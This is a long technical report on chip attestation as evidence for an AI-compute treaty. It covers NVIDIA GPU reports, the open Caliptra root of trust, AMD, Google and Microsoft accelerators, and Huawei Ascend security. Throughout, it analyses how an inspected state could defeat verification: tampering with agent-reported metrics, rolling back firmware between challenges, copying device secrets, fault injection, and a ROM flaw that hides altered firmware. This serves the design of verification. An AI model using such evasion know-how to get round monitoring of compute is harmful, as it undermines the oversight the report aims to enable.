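According to Converge Digest, a trade publication, Fleet Intelligence measures GPU utilization, memory bandwidth and power draw, and also checks the firmware. These measurements would help an inspector estimate how busy a cluster was. But they come from an agent program on the operator's servers, and the claims list has no field for them. An inspected state that controls the servers could change the numbers before anyone outside saw them, while the firmware check continued to pass.

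### From one GPU to a rack

Training clusters need GPUs that work together, and NVIDIA has extended attestation to groups of GPUs in stages. Hopper's basic mode allows one GPU per confidential virtual machine. Protected PCIe mode combines eight Hopper GPUs and the four NVSwitches between them, and the attestation includes the configuration of both. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, which covers software containers in confidential virtual machines, lists multi-GPU configurations for the Blackwell B200 and B300. All GPUs in the server must be in the same mode and belong to the same virtual machine.

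When several GPUs are attested together, the token contains one overall result and a separate set of claims for each GPU. Intel accepts up to eight GPUs per request, the number in a typical server. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs would need 128 requests, and nothing in the resulting tokens would show that the servers belong to the same cluster.

Large racks have more parts to attest. In the GB200 system, which connects Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's Grace CPUs, the NVSwitches sit in separate trays. According to NVIDIA, each tray has five external security chips that report on the firmware of its management controller, its CPU, a programmable logic chip and the two switches. A sixth chip, a TPM like those in many ordinary computers, covers the programs that start the tray's operating system and some of its settings.

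NVIDIA certifies all these keys, but the verifier gets separate reports and has to assemble them. The management controller collects five, and the verifier has to get the TPM's report in another way. The verifier needs a login for either method, which the inspected state would have to provide. The nonce is optional in one of the commands, and the management controller generates one if the verifier leaves it out. Inspectors would have to supply their own nonce every time, since the controller belongs to the inspected state.

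On a Rubin rack, one report would have to cover the 72 GPUs and, according to VentureBeat, 36 CPUs. Nertney and Gilson called this binding problem unsolved. Their talk also covered out-of-band attestation, which doesn't go through the server's operating system. That would suit inspectors, who currently receive a GPU's report through a driver that the inspected state can modify.

### What 1,024 valid reports establish

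Suppose the verifying state challenges every GPU in the declared cluster, does all the checks itself and gets 1,024 passes. It now has 65,536 measurement records. They establish that at least 1,024 chips with NVIDIA-certified keys are switched on, with firmware that matches values NVIDIA published, secure boot on and debug facilities off.

Each GPU has a unique ID, so inspectors can record all 1,024 and notice later if one disappears or an unknown one takes its place. They can also see from the reports which firmware versions are in use and demand an update after someone finds a flaw.

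The reports are very weak evidence about training. If half the GPUs had been idle for a month while the other half trained a forbidden model, all of their reports could contain the same claims apart from IDs and nonces. A set of 1,024 passing reports covers none of the 69% of chip-hours that the inspected state has to account for.

Attestation reports also provide little information about the days between two challenges. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, after which it doesn't slow down individual requests. The claims list contains no start time or count of restarts. If the chip's rollback protection permits it, an inspected state could pass one challenge, restart its GPUs with an older firmware version that NVIDIA had also signed, and restore the approved version before the next challenge. More frequent and unannounced challenges would make this harder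 to hide. But even passing reports every minute would show only that the same firmware was present each time, and that firmware can run both permitted and forbidden training.

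## What is Caliptra, and what can outsiders check about it?

Outsiders can't read the design of NVIDIA's FSP, and Baker and colleagues want leading AI chips to have open, well-vetted security hardware. The closest existing candidate is Caliptra, a root-of-trust design that any chip maker can copy into its chips. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed it together. Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, presented it in 2022 at a summit of the Open Compute Project (OCP), an industry group that shares designs for data-center hardware. OCP publishes the major revisions of the specification, and CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation body for open chip designs, hosts the code.

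Caliptra takes up about a quarter of a square millimeter on a modern manufacturing process (CHIPS Alliance, 2025), and it starts and generates its keys in less than 200 milliseconds. Cost and speed are therefore weak reasons for a chip maker to leave it out. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips.

### How a chip with Caliptra starts

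In version 1, Caliptra works only in what its developers call passive mode. It keeps and signs the record of start-up, while the chip around it does most of the loading. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification for version 2.1, describes the sequence:

1. When the power comes on, Caliptra and the chip's own start-up processor both begin to run, each from its own read-only memory (ROM).
2. Caliptra's ROM sets itself up and signals that it is ready.
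3. The chip's ROM fetches the first piece of changeable firmware. If this is Caliptra's own firmware, the chip's ROM passes it to Caliptra, whose ROM checks the signatures, measures the firmware and starts it. If it belongs to another part of the chip, the chip's ROM hashes it and deposits the hash in Caliptra before running it.
4. Each further piece of the chip's firmware loads, checks and measures the next one, and deposits the measurement before handing over control.
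5. Caliptra's firmware, once it runs, can sign reports of everything the chip has deposited.

Caliptra's ROM can hold at most eight deposited measurements before Caliptra's firmware takes over. A chip that exceeds this limit must switch off attestation until the next full restart, because otherwise its reports would omit measurements.

Most of the measurements therefore come from the chip. If the chip's ROM deposits a false hash, Caliptra signs it. The specification's threat table lists this attack but leaves the countermeasure column blank. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023), a review that Microsoft commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, also concluded that in passive mode Caliptra can't measure the component that loads Caliptra's firmware, so that component is the real root of measurement. Outsiders who read all of Caliptra's code still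 have to trust a part of the chip that they can't read.

### One secret and the keys that follow from it

Caliptra's identity scheme follows the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* builds on the same standard. Under DICE, a chip stores one permanent secret and recomputes all its other secrets each time it starts. Each program combines its own secret with a hash of the next program and passes the result to that program without revealing its own secret. DICE calls this result a compound device identifier (CDI).

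Caliptra has two pieces of changeable firmware, a small one called the first mutable code (FMC) and a larger one called the runtime firmware. In outline, the calculation is

CDI_FMC = HMAC(CDI_LDevID, H(FMC) ‖ S)

CDI_RT = HMAC(CDI_FMC, H(runtime firmware))

HMAC is a hash function that takes a secret as well as a message, and H is an ordinary hash. CDI_LDevID is the secret that Caliptra's ROM holds at this point. S covers the public key of the chip's owner and the chip's security state, such as whether debugging is on. Caliptra derives a signing key from each CDI.

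As with NVIDIA's attestation key, a key stolen from flawed runtime firmware can't be used to impersonate a repaired version. Compromising the FMC is worse, because anyone who knows CDI_FMC can derive the key for every runtime version.

| Key | What it depends on | Who signs its certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial device identity (IDevID) | The secret in the chip's fuses | The maker, during manufacture |
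| Local device identity (LDevID) | The same secret and random bits added in the field | IDevID |
| FMC alias key | The LDevID's secret, the FMC, the security state and the owner's key | LDevID |
| Runtime alias key | The FMC's secret and the runtime firmware | FMC alias key |
| Keys for the rest of the chip | The runtime firmware's secret and the deposited measurements | Runtime alias key |

The verifier reads the measurements from the certificates in this chain. Other parts of the chip can use the keys in the last row to sign messages without holding the chip's permanent secret.

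Caliptra's fuses hold that secret, the unique device secret, only in scrambled form. At each full restart, the hardware unscrambles it, derives the next secret from it and wipes it. Firmware can never read it. But a whole class of chips shares the same unscrambling key. According to the specification, any key of this kind can be expected to become worthless within a number of quarters, because someone will eventually extract it by destroying one chip.

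The LDevID is a second defense, in case someone copied the device secret in the factory or in transit. That person could compute the IDevID and imitate the chip on an ordinary computer, with a genuine certificate from the maker. So after delivery, the owner has the chip burn new random bits, called field entropy, into its fuses. At the next restart, the chip produces an LDevID that the thief can't compute. The owner records it and checks the chip against it from then on.

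For a treaty, inspectors could attend this step on all 1,024 accelerators and record each LDevID. That would make any copies a chip maker had kept of its chips' secrets less useful to it. But the scheme assumes that no attacker can extract the field entropy later, and the inspected state would have the chips in its own laboratories for years. The scheme also needs new chips, because each chip has only two slots for field entropy and a previous owner may have filled both. The verifying state would have to keep its own list of valid chips, since Caliptra has no general service for revoking LDevID certificates.

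### A record of updates

The owner can update Caliptra's firmware without restarting the chip. A report that contained only the start-up version and the current one could then miss a flawed version in between. Caliptra therefore keeps two kinds of register. One holds the measurement of the current firmware, and the other extends its old value with every new measurement, in the way the register R does in measured boot. If a chip went from version A through B to C, the second register contains

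H(H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ B) ‖ C)

whereas a chip that skipped B has H(H(0 ‖ A) ‖ C). The verifier asks for a log of updates, recomputes the value and compares it with the signed one. The server can store the log anywhere, because an altered log no longer gives the right value.

This covers the time between two challenges better than NVIDIA's claims do, but a full restart clears the record. Only rollback protection then stops a country from restarting with older firmware between challenges. Caliptra keeps the lowest permitted version number in a fuse counter, which blocks older versions only after someone has raised it. The maker can disable the check with another fuse, but Caliptra includes that setting in a measurement, so a verifier would notice.

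Caliptra has 32 such registers of 384 bits each. The specification reserves five and leaves the other 27 for measurements that other components submit through a command. Treaty software could use them to record other facts about a chip, but Caliptra would sign whatever it received, so the record would be only as reliable as the software that supplied it.

### Two signatures on the firmware

Caliptra can check two signatures on its firmware, one from the maker and one from the chip's owner, who may be a cloud company or, under a treaty, the inspected state. The maker burns a hash of its public keys into the chip's fuses. Caliptra's ROM checks the keys in the firmware file against this hash, confirms that the maker hasn't revoked the key in use, and then verifies both signatures over the file's contents.

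The effect of the owner's signature depends on the fuses. If they hold a hash of the owner's keys, Caliptra runs only firmware that the owner has signed. If they don't, it accepts whatever owner key comes with the firmware file, keeps that key until the next full restart, and includes it in the FMC alias certificate. Anyone can then sign as the owner, but the verifier can see whose key was used. Slides from Hot Chips (2023), a chip-industry conference, call this "stateless" owner authorization.

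If an inspected state's key is in the fuses, the state could stop a foreign maker from secretly installing a special firmware version. It couldn't install its own version either, because the maker must always sign the firmware. According to SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, Microsoft's Bryan Kelly said the firmware has to be the open-source version, with no proprietary variants. The verifying state has no key in this arrangement and learns about the firmware only from reports. A treaty might change that by having several parties sign jointly.

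In passive mode, the two-signature rule covers only Caliptra's own firmware. The chip's maker decides which signatures the rest of the firmware needs, including the code that manages an accelerator's computing units.

Ownership transfer depends on the same mechanism. The old owner must delete, disable or protect its secrets before the transfer. If the chip has no owner hash in its fuses, the new owner then signs the maker's firmware with its own key and restarts the chip. This gives the chip a new FMC alias key, and the new owner doesn't have to rely on any certificate from the old one. The owner can't change mid-session, because Caliptra's ROM won't complete an update without a restart if the owner's key has changed.

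A chip with an owner hash in its fuses is harder to pass on. The hash covers a list of keys, and the owner can switch between them, but the chip won't start firmware signed with another owner's key. The specification also warns that second-hand buyers may find no free slots for field entropy, although the chip's identity still works without them. Inspectors who had recorded the owner's key would notice a new one, but they couldn't tell from the report whether the chip had been sold or the owner had only replaced its key.

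### What versions 2.0 and 2.1 add

Before version 2.0, specified in July 2025, Caliptra mostly kept records. Version 2.0 added a subsystem mode, in which Caliptra is the root of trust for the whole chip and decides what may run. In this mode, a second processor, the Manufacturer Control Unit, runs the firmware that differs between chip models. After power-up, Caliptra checks and starts its own firmware, checks a signed manifest for the rest of the chip, and then checks the control unit's firmware before letting it run. The control unit fetches everything else and requests Caliptra's authorization for each piece.

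This answers much of the criticism by Kisliakov and colleagues that another component had to load Caliptra's firmware. The rest of the chip still matters, since the control unit's ROM starts along with Caliptra's, and the maker can load some settings before Caliptra's firmware runs. The chip has to deposit measurements of these too.

Subsystem mode also includes streaming boot, in which another component on the board, typically the controller that manages the server, sends firmware to the chip over a simple connection at start-up. If the stored firmware is damaged, the server can supply a good copy. On a treaty cluster, the inspected state would own this controller and could refuse to send firmware or send a different version, but Caliptra would still check the firmware's signatures.

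The third addition is post-quantum signatures. A large quantum computer could break the elliptic-curve signatures that most attestation uses, and somebody who broke the maker's key could issue certificates for chips that don't exist. Caliptra's certificates now have two signatures, one elliptic-curve and one ML-DSA-87, which is meant to resist quantum computers. Quantum resistance matters more for a treaty than for a cloud customer, because the identity certificates are valid until the end of 9999 and the maker can't renew the IDevID.

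Version 2.1 appeared in October 2025. Its additions include ownership transfer within the subsystem, a post-quantum method for agreeing on encryption keys, and key management for encrypted storage drives, according to *Caliptra 2.1* by Microsoft's Bryankel (2025). The complete subsystem has 1,640,145 logic gates, about 62% of them for cryptography and key storage. A reviewer therefore has more to check than in the small block of version 1.

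### What is open and what is not

CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's circuit description (register-transfer level code, or RTL), ROM and firmware under the Apache 2.0 license. According to Bryankel, each release includes its tests and validation results. These materials cover only Caliptra, which is one block of a chip.

| Part | Open to outsiders? | Who controls it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification, RTL, ROM code, firmware code, tests | Yes | Caliptra's technical committee |
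| Other circuits and firmware on the chip | Up to the maker | Maker |
| Physical layout, analog parts such as the noise source for random numbers | Outside the project | Maker and its factory |
| Fuses and the process that fills them | Outside the project | Maker and its factory |
| Private keys for firmware and certificates | Necessarily secret | Maker, and the owner for its own signature |

Published source code is useful evidence about the firmware because an expert can read it, compile it and compare the hash of the result with the one in a chip's report. This comparison works only if the same source always compiles to the same file. Neither state could check NVIDIA's GSP-RM this way.

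Outsiders can't check the circuits with the same comparison. Design software turns RTL into a network of gates, engineers arrange the gates on the chip, and a factory makes the result in silicon. At each stage, someone could add a few transistors or change the contents of the ROM. The report wouldn't show the change, because the altered circuit produces the report. A finished chip also has no file that an outsider could hash and compare. Checking that the silicon matches the design takes physical methods, such as imaging the chip.

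Even if a chip's circuits match Caliptra's published design exactly, that does not show who knows the secrets stored in its fuses. The specification allows three ways to create the device secret. Caliptra can generate it with its own random number generator, a factory machine can supply it, or Caliptra can combine the two. If a machine supplies it, the maker could keep a copy. With that copy and the unscrambling key, which the maker also knows, it could produce valid reports for chips that are switched off or doing something else. The verifying state would have no way to detect this, even if every line of Caliptra's published source were correct.

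The factory's certificates have a similar weakness. The maker signs an IDevID certificate when a chip requests one during manufacture, and in version 1.0 someone with access to the connection could submit a request for their own key. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of these requests. The specification leaves factory security to the maker. Its threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package or remove its layers, which a well-resourced inspected state could attempt.

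According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, which promotes such audits, a chipmaker must pass a trademark audit before it can claim to use Caliptra. This discourages chipmakers from selling altered copies under the name. The audit is less reassuring to a state that suspects the chipmaker of acting for a hostile government, since the chipmaker could submit an unaltered chip for the audit and deliver a different one.

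### What reviewers have found

Kisliakov and colleagues examined the ROM and firmware in August and September 2023, before the release of specification 1.0. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the work. They reported 26 findings, of which two were high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. By mid-October the developers had fixed all but one informational finding, whose risk they accepted.

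One of the high-risk flaws was in the ROM. Caliptra shared a circuit for computing hashes with the rest of the chip, and a malicious component could interfere with that circuit so that Caliptra verified a clean firmware file but ran a malicious one. The other flaw could cause a report to contain a certificate for one key and a signature made with another. The reviewers praised the use of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. However, the code contained hundreds of sections that switch off some of Rust's checks, and the reviewers did not have time to examine them all.

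The reviewers were more critical of the defenses against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's power or clock at the right moment to make it skip an instruction. Caliptra relied on software checks that covered only part of the ROM. The reviewers recommended hardware sensors, because an attacker who has a chip for a long time, as an inspected state would, can repeat the attempt until it works.

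A team with 30 person-days can't rule out further flaws, and more have been found. OSV's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the ROM of version 2.1 that let altered firmware run while reports still showed the approved version. To exploit it, an attacker first had to compromise the control unit's firmware. Because the flaw is in the ROM, chips already built keep the faulty code.

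The 2023 review did not cover the full RTL, but the reviewers briefly checked the elliptic-curve circuits and found none of the usual mistakes. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, a set of slides, lists RTL, ROM and firmware as audited under SAFE, OCP's security review program. These audits give a treaty partner limited information. IOActive (2026), one of the review firms, keeps its final report confidential and provides a short signed version for publication. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* notes that SAFE has no pass mark beyond completing the assessment.

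The main advantage of an open design is that states could review it themselves. The RTL runs to more than 300,000 lines, and SemiWiki reported that a scanning tool from Caspia had produced ten critical and over 50 high-priority findings in it. Caspia sells the tool, so its count isn't strong evidence of real flaws, but the company didn't need anyone's permission to run the scan. The inspected state can also search the code for a flaw to keep secret, so the verifying state would have to search at least as hard.

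### Who decides what goes in

Caliptra's technical committee consists of its four founders, the American companies AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Major technical decisions need three quarters of the votes, so any three members can overrule the fourth. The committee also decides on the project's governance and licenses the trademark.

Anyone may attend the meetings, and anyone who signs a contribution agreement may propose changes. Small changes go straight to the public code repository for review. For a large change, the contributor must write a proposal, discuss it with the member companies and get the committee's approval, according to Whitehead and Trippel's *Caliptra Contributing Process*.

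No Chinese firm sits on this committee. Chinese organizations do have seats on the governing board of CHIPS Alliance, which sets overall policy for Caliptra and the other projects it hosts. CHIPS Alliance's *Governance* lists board members from ISCAS, the software institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and from VeriSilicon, a chip-design company based in Shanghai. The alliance leaves day-to-day technical decisions largely to the projects, so a board seat gives little say over Caliptra's circuits. For the OCP summit of October 2026, CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and NVIDIA in the sessions on Caliptra and a related processor design.

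The Apache license lets a Chinese chip maker use, copy and change the Caliptra design without asking anyone, but it would need a trademark license from the four American companies to sell the result under the Caliptra name.

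## Which AMD, Google and Microsoft accelerators carry Caliptra?

The clearest case of Caliptra in a product is a server CPU line, AMD's EPYC 9006 series (Venice), launched in July 2026. AMD lists "Integrated Caliptra" for the series in a table of security features. AMD describes the security of its newest accelerators without mentioning Caliptra. The evidence for Google's and Microsoft's accelerators is weaker, consisting of plans from 2022 and a general claim of adoption from 2025.

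All three companies sit on Caliptra's technical committee, but membership doesn't oblige them to put the design in their chips; CHIPS Alliance tells contributors that signing up is free and carries no obligation. After the 2022 OCP summit, SemiAnalysis reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. In its headline, SemiAnalysis said Caliptra would be in "every chip" from the four founders. In October 2025, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" since version 1.0 but named no product.

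For a treaty, a negotiator would have to know how far each product has come:

- **Announced:** the company has said that the chip will contain Caliptra.
- **Shipped in silicon:** customers have chips with the circuits in them.
- **Switched on:** the maker has filled the fuses, the chip's firmware deposits its measurements, and the server passes on Caliptra's reports.
- **Open to an outside check:** someone other than the maker and the operator can challenge the chip and has the certificates and reference values to judge the answer.

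A product can get stuck between any two of these.

### AMD's CPUs

AMD's older security block is the AMD Secure Processor, a small processor inside its CPUs. It starts by running a program stored in read-only memory on the chip, and that program checks and loads a larger one from outside the chip. The larger program checks the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server, and only then lets the main processor cores run. Afterwards, the Secure Processor carries out commands for SEV, AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines, and manages the keys that encrypt their memory.

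Caliptra did not replace this processor. AMD lists both an enhanced Secure Processor and Caliptra for the EPYC 9006, along with post-quantum support for "LMS only". LMS is a hash-based signature scheme that should resist quantum computers. In CHIPS Alliance's roadmap, Caliptra 1.0 and 1.1 support LMS, and 2.0 adds ML-DSA, the post-quantum scheme for certificates. If "LMS only" refers to Caliptra, the CPU probably contains version 1, which works only in passive mode. A verifying state would then have to trust the Secure Processor as well, and the reports would have no post-quantum signature.

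StorageReview reports that the new CPU's security is certified at Level 1 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic modules. Level 1 is the lowest of four levels and requires almost no physical protection, so the certificate is no evidence that the chip could withstand physical attacks by a state's laboratory. StorageReview also describes a feature called Device Provenance, a manufacturing history that the chip can attest to. This could help inspectors track chips from the factory onward, although they would have to rely on AMD's account of its own supply chain.

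According to CRN's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026), AMD's chief executive Lisa Su said in July that the CPU was in full production and that large server makers and cloud providers would roll it out in the fourth quarter. Caliptra is therefore in manufactured chips. AMD's table does not show whether Caliptra is active on delivery or who can request a report from it.

### AMD's accelerators

AMD launched the first MI300 accelerators in December 2023, and CHIPS Alliance's roadmap dates Caliptra 1.0 to February 2024. The MI300 could therefore contain at most a pre-release version of Caliptra.

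AMD's May 2025 datasheet for the MI350 series lists secure boot, secure update and recovery, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which verifies that a GPU is genuine. Caliptra also builds its identity on DICE, but other roots of trust can too, so the term doesn't prove that these GPUs carry Caliptra. The datasheet also doesn't define "platform-level", which could describe either a separate security chip on the board or a block inside the GPU.

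AMD's white paper on the architecture of the MI455X, the flagship of the MI400 series, describes a "silicon root of trust" on the chip. It supports SPDM, a standard protocol that lets the components of a server request certificates and measurements from each other. Because SPDM is public, an inspector's software could use the same messages for any maker's chip. But SPDM doesn't specify which measurements a chip reports, and in the white paper AMD doesn't list them or explain where an outsider could get reference values.

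AMD named Caliptra for the CPU but not for the GPU of the same generation. This is weak evidence that the GPU doesn't have it, because the white paper has only a few paragraphs on security, and a company may leave out the origin of a block that few buyers ask about.

AMD's Helios rack combines 72 MI455X GPUs with 18 EPYC 9006 CPUs. Each compute tray holds four GPUs and one CPU, so a cluster of 1,024 accelerators would need 256 trays, or a little over 14 racks. The 256 CPUs could use Caliptra to report on their own firmware. In principle, software on each CPU could also fetch the four GPUs' measurements over SPDM and store them in Caliptra's free registers. But the inspected state would run that software, so the report would have to cover the software too.

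Inspectors would also need to know some of the GPU's settings. The operator chooses at start-up whether a GPU works as one, two, four or eight partitions. Encryption of the links between GPUs is optional, and operators can divide the rack's internal network to isolate groups of GPUs. Dividing the network resembles the bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart propose for inference chips. It would help a treaty only if the measurements included the setting and if something also limited the rack's connections to other racks, which can carry up to 43 terabytes per second.

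At the launch on 23 July, AMD (2026) said that Helios was in production and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were among the companies that had chosen it. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) expected the first shipments in the same quarter. OpenAI planned to bring its first racks online from the fourth quarter, and Meta was testing workloads on Helios. According to Peddie's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* (2026), the MI430X, a sister chip for scientific computing and national AI projects, will not ship until the first half of 2027.

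### Trusted execution environments on AMD GPUs

AMD's accelerators have also moved toward confidential computing, whether or not they carry Caliptra. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 survey by elsiejang1, found that only NVIDIA appeared to offer it on the accelerator itself, while AMD GPUs relied on the CPU. An extension of SEV lets a confidential virtual machine accept a GPU as a trusted device. The CPU and GPU then authenticate each other and encrypt the traffic between them, but the GPU has no shielded environment of its own. In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs described this kind of bridge as a fallback that is not fully secure and that side channels, such as timing, may undermine.

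AMD's brochure for the MI350P, a plug-in card version that AMD launched in July 2026, fits this description. In it, AMD recommends combining the card with EPYC 9005 CPUs and SEV for confidential AI.

In the white paper, AMD says the MI455X itself has a trusted execution environment, so the survey is out of date for AMD's newest chip. AMD also says that this environment can extend across all the GPUs a virtual machine uses, and that the hardware can encrypt traffic between them with AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher. The white paper doesn't explain how the GPU protects its own memory. The launch announcement for the MI400 series (AMD, 2026) lists secure boot and the encrypted links but no trusted execution environment. Neither document describes how a customer would verify that the protection is on.

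### Google's TPUs

Google's Titan and OpenTitan security chips are different from Caliptra. Titan is a separate chip that Google puts on its server boards to check their start-up firmware. OpenTitan is an open-source project that Google co-founded for a similar stand-alone chip. A Titan chip would sit next to a TPU, whereas Caliptra would sit inside it, so Titan could be used to verify the server but not what the TPU's own processors run.

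Google's TPUv7 (Ironwood) has an on-chip root of trust, secure boot, and protected test and debug functions, according to elsiejang1. The description doesn't identify the root of trust's design, which could be Caliptra, a relative of Titan or something else. Secure boot alone would not give an inspector a signed report to check.

At an October 2025 workshop of the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, a Google representative said that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. This corrected the impression elsiejang1 had gotten from two blog posts that TPUv7 supports it. The representative said that customers could use NVIDIA GPUs in Google's cloud instead, and that more demand might put the feature on the TPU roadmap. Google Cloud offers confidential virtual machines on AMD and Intel CPUs, but they don't protect data once it is on the TPU.

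The representative's statement is the strongest evidence on TPUs, and it covers the generations up to October 2025. It is unclear whether Google has since added confidential computing or whether any TPU contains Caliptra.

### Microsoft and NVIDIA

Microsoft has promoted Caliptra as much as any company, but it is unclear whether its own chips carry it. Microsoft announced the first generations of Maia, its line of AI accelerators, and Cobalt, its line of server CPUs, in November 2023. Caliptra 1.0 was not ready then, so those chips could at most have used an early version. It is also not established whether later generations have Caliptra, or whether Maia has a trusted execution environment.

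SemiAnalysis gathered from engineers at the 2022 summit that Microsoft and Google would also require Caliptra in their suppliers' chips, covering all compute, networking, and memory and storage controller chips for their data centers. Outsiders can test the founders' commitment by checking whether those chips comply. Microsoft has chosen Helios racks, so if the requirement is in force, the MI455X should contain Caliptra or have an exemption. AMD's documents don't settle the matter, but Microsoft could do so by publishing its purchasing requirements.

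NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs use the Foundation Security Processor as their root of trust. They could still have a Caliptra block elsewhere on the chip, since Caliptra's passive mode lets another processor control start-up. NVIDIA's seat on the committee is not evidence of such a block, and it has not been established that any NVIDIA GPU uses Caliptra.

### The products compared

In the table, "not named" means that the maker describes the chip's security without mentioning Caliptra. "Not checked" is not evidence that a chip has or lacks Caliptra. The table includes NVIDIA's GPUs for comparison.

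| Chip | Caliptra | Root of trust | What it attests | Who can check | Source date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD MI300 series | Not checked; 1.0 came later than the chip | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| AMD MI350 series | Not named | Secure boot with DICE identity, design not named | That the GPU is genuine | Not stated | May 2025 |
| AMD MI455X | Not named | Block on the chip, design not named | Measurements over SPDM, list not given | Not stated | Mid-2026 |
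| AMD EPYC 9006 (CPU) | In manufactured silicon; not known if switched on | AMD Secure Processor with Caliptra | Start-up firmware, if Caliptra is on | Not stated for Caliptra | Mid-2026 |
| Google TPUv7 | Not named | Block on the chip, design not named | Not stated | Not stated | October 2025 |
| Microsoft Maia, Cobalt (CPU) | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | – |
| NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell | Not checked | Foundation Security Processor | Firmware and configuration | Anyone with the report, NVIDIA's certificates and its reference files | 2025–2026 |

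Only NVIDIA's row is complete under "who can check". Although its security processor is closed and Caliptra's design is open, outsiders can do more today with NVIDIA's reports because NVIDIA publishes the accompanying tools and reference files.

### When one firm designs, owns and operates the chip

Even with Caliptra switched on, a report from a TPU or a Maia chip would be weaker evidence than one from a chip that its maker sells to other companies. A report from a rented NVIDIA GPU helps the customer because the cloud company that operates the chip can't forge NVIDIA's signature. Google would both operate the TPUs in its own cloud and hold their certificate keys, so it could deceive a customer by signing a false certificate as easily as by loading different firmware.

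Attestation on such a chip mostly serves the company itself. It could reveal that someone altered a board during repair, or that an employee loaded unapproved firmware. According to elsiejang1, Google DeepMind had a similar purpose when it listed TPUs with confidential computing under the highest security level of its May 2024 safety framework. At that level, people, including the company's own staff, should generally have no access to a model's weights.

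Caliptra's two firmware signatures give little extra protection here, because the maker and the owner are the same company. An inspected state that could compel that company would control the firmware, the certificates and the reference values.

Amazon is in the same position with Trainium, its own AI chip. Before a model's weights are decrypted, Amazon offers customers proof that approved software is running, but its shielded environments have run only on the CPU.

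Outsiders also have fewer opportunities to examine the chip. Gu and colleagues could analyze the H100's start-up process and reports because they had a working H100. A cloud company that keeps its accelerators in its own data centers can prevent this kind of research, and a verifying state could not quietly buy a few chips to open in its own laboratory.

A single company could switch on attestation across its whole fleet and publish the reference values without waiting for customers or server makers, which would be useful for a treaty. The obstacle may be demand more than engineering. At the workshop, Google's representative said that TPUs were waiting for more interest, and elsiejang1 learned there that NVIDIA began its research on confidential GPUs because one customer asked for it.

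## What security is built into Huawei's Ascend accelerators?

Huawei designs the Ascend NPU, the Kunpeng CPU, the chip that manages the server and the cloud platform that rents them out. A verifying state that inspected an Ascend cluster would therefore depend on one company for almost all its evidence. Huawei (2025) described the security of this hardware in a September 2025 white paper, which covers products from phones to storage systems and has about four pages on Ascend. According to its legal notice, a customer's purchase may not include all of the features described.

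### Roots of trust in an Ascend server

The Ascend NPU contains a hardware root of trust, as does the baseboard management controller (BMC), the chip operators use to switch on, monitor and update a server remotely. According to Huawei, both roots of trust verify firmware, generate keys, and support secure boot and DICE, the identity scheme that Caliptra also uses. Huawei doesn't explain which Ascend firmware is used to calculate the NPU's DICE keys.

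Huawei's *Hardware RoT*, a documentation page for Kunpeng servers, has more detail on the CPU and the BMC. Huawei programs a root public key and a separate root key into fuses on each chip. The CPU also has a hardware security module (HSM), an isolated block for keys and cryptography. Huawei says the HSM has defenses against physical attacks, fault injection and side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power draw).

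Ascend servers also accept a standard TPM, which can record measurements of the server's software at start-up. On Kunpeng servers, the BMC's software, iBMC, supports the TCM, the Chinese counterpart of the TPM. A server with both Ascend and Kunpeng processors can therefore have several components that take measurements, and an inspector would need to know which one signed a given report.

The most interesting Ascend feature for a treaty is Huawei's NPU application measurement. Besides checking firmware at start-up, an Ascend system can continuously measure key files, the NPU's running status and mandatory access control policies. These policies limit what each program may open, and the program can't change them. As described, this goes further than NVIDIA's attestation report, which covers firmware and configuration. If the key files included a training program, the measurements could identify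 it.

Huawei doesn't say who chooses the key files, how often the system measures them or what "running status" includes. If the server's operator chooses the files, an inspected state could leave its training program off the list.

### The NPU as a shielded environment

Huawei's NPU TEE is a trusted execution environment whose boundary is the NPU. The server's operating system, drivers and AI runtime framework are outside it. A "TEE extension component" connects the NPU to a protected bus and isolates its memory, so even an administrator can't read the user's inputs, the model's parameters or the intermediate results. After a user's task finishes, the NPU wipes the memory before it serves another user. The root of trust measures the software on the NPU and produces a report with the chip's identity and security status.

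Huawei says models written for common frameworks such as PyTorch run without changes. In the white paper's summary, Huawei promises protection for training and fine-tuning as well as inference, but the detailed description is almost entirely about inference. Huawei gives no performance figures for the NPU TEE.

The only named user is Celia, the assistant on Huawei's phones. Requests too demanding for the phone go to a cloud server, where the model runs inside the NPU's confidential domain. According to the white paper, the server must complete remote attestation based on its TPM before it can receive any data, but it is unclear whether the phone ever receives a report from the NPU.

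For clusters, Huawei proposes a communication system called Unisec. It sorts nodes and chips into trusted groups, admits only those that have passed measurement, and encrypts traffic with keys shared within each group. These groups somewhat resemble the groups of 128 accelerators that a treaty might use to keep inference chips from being used for training. But Unisec forms its groups according to the task, so the operator would presumably decide which chips belong to each, and Huawei describes no limit on the bandwidth between groups. The encryption would also hide the traffic's content from network taps, one of the other verification methods that Baker and colleagues rely on.

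### Obfuscated weights

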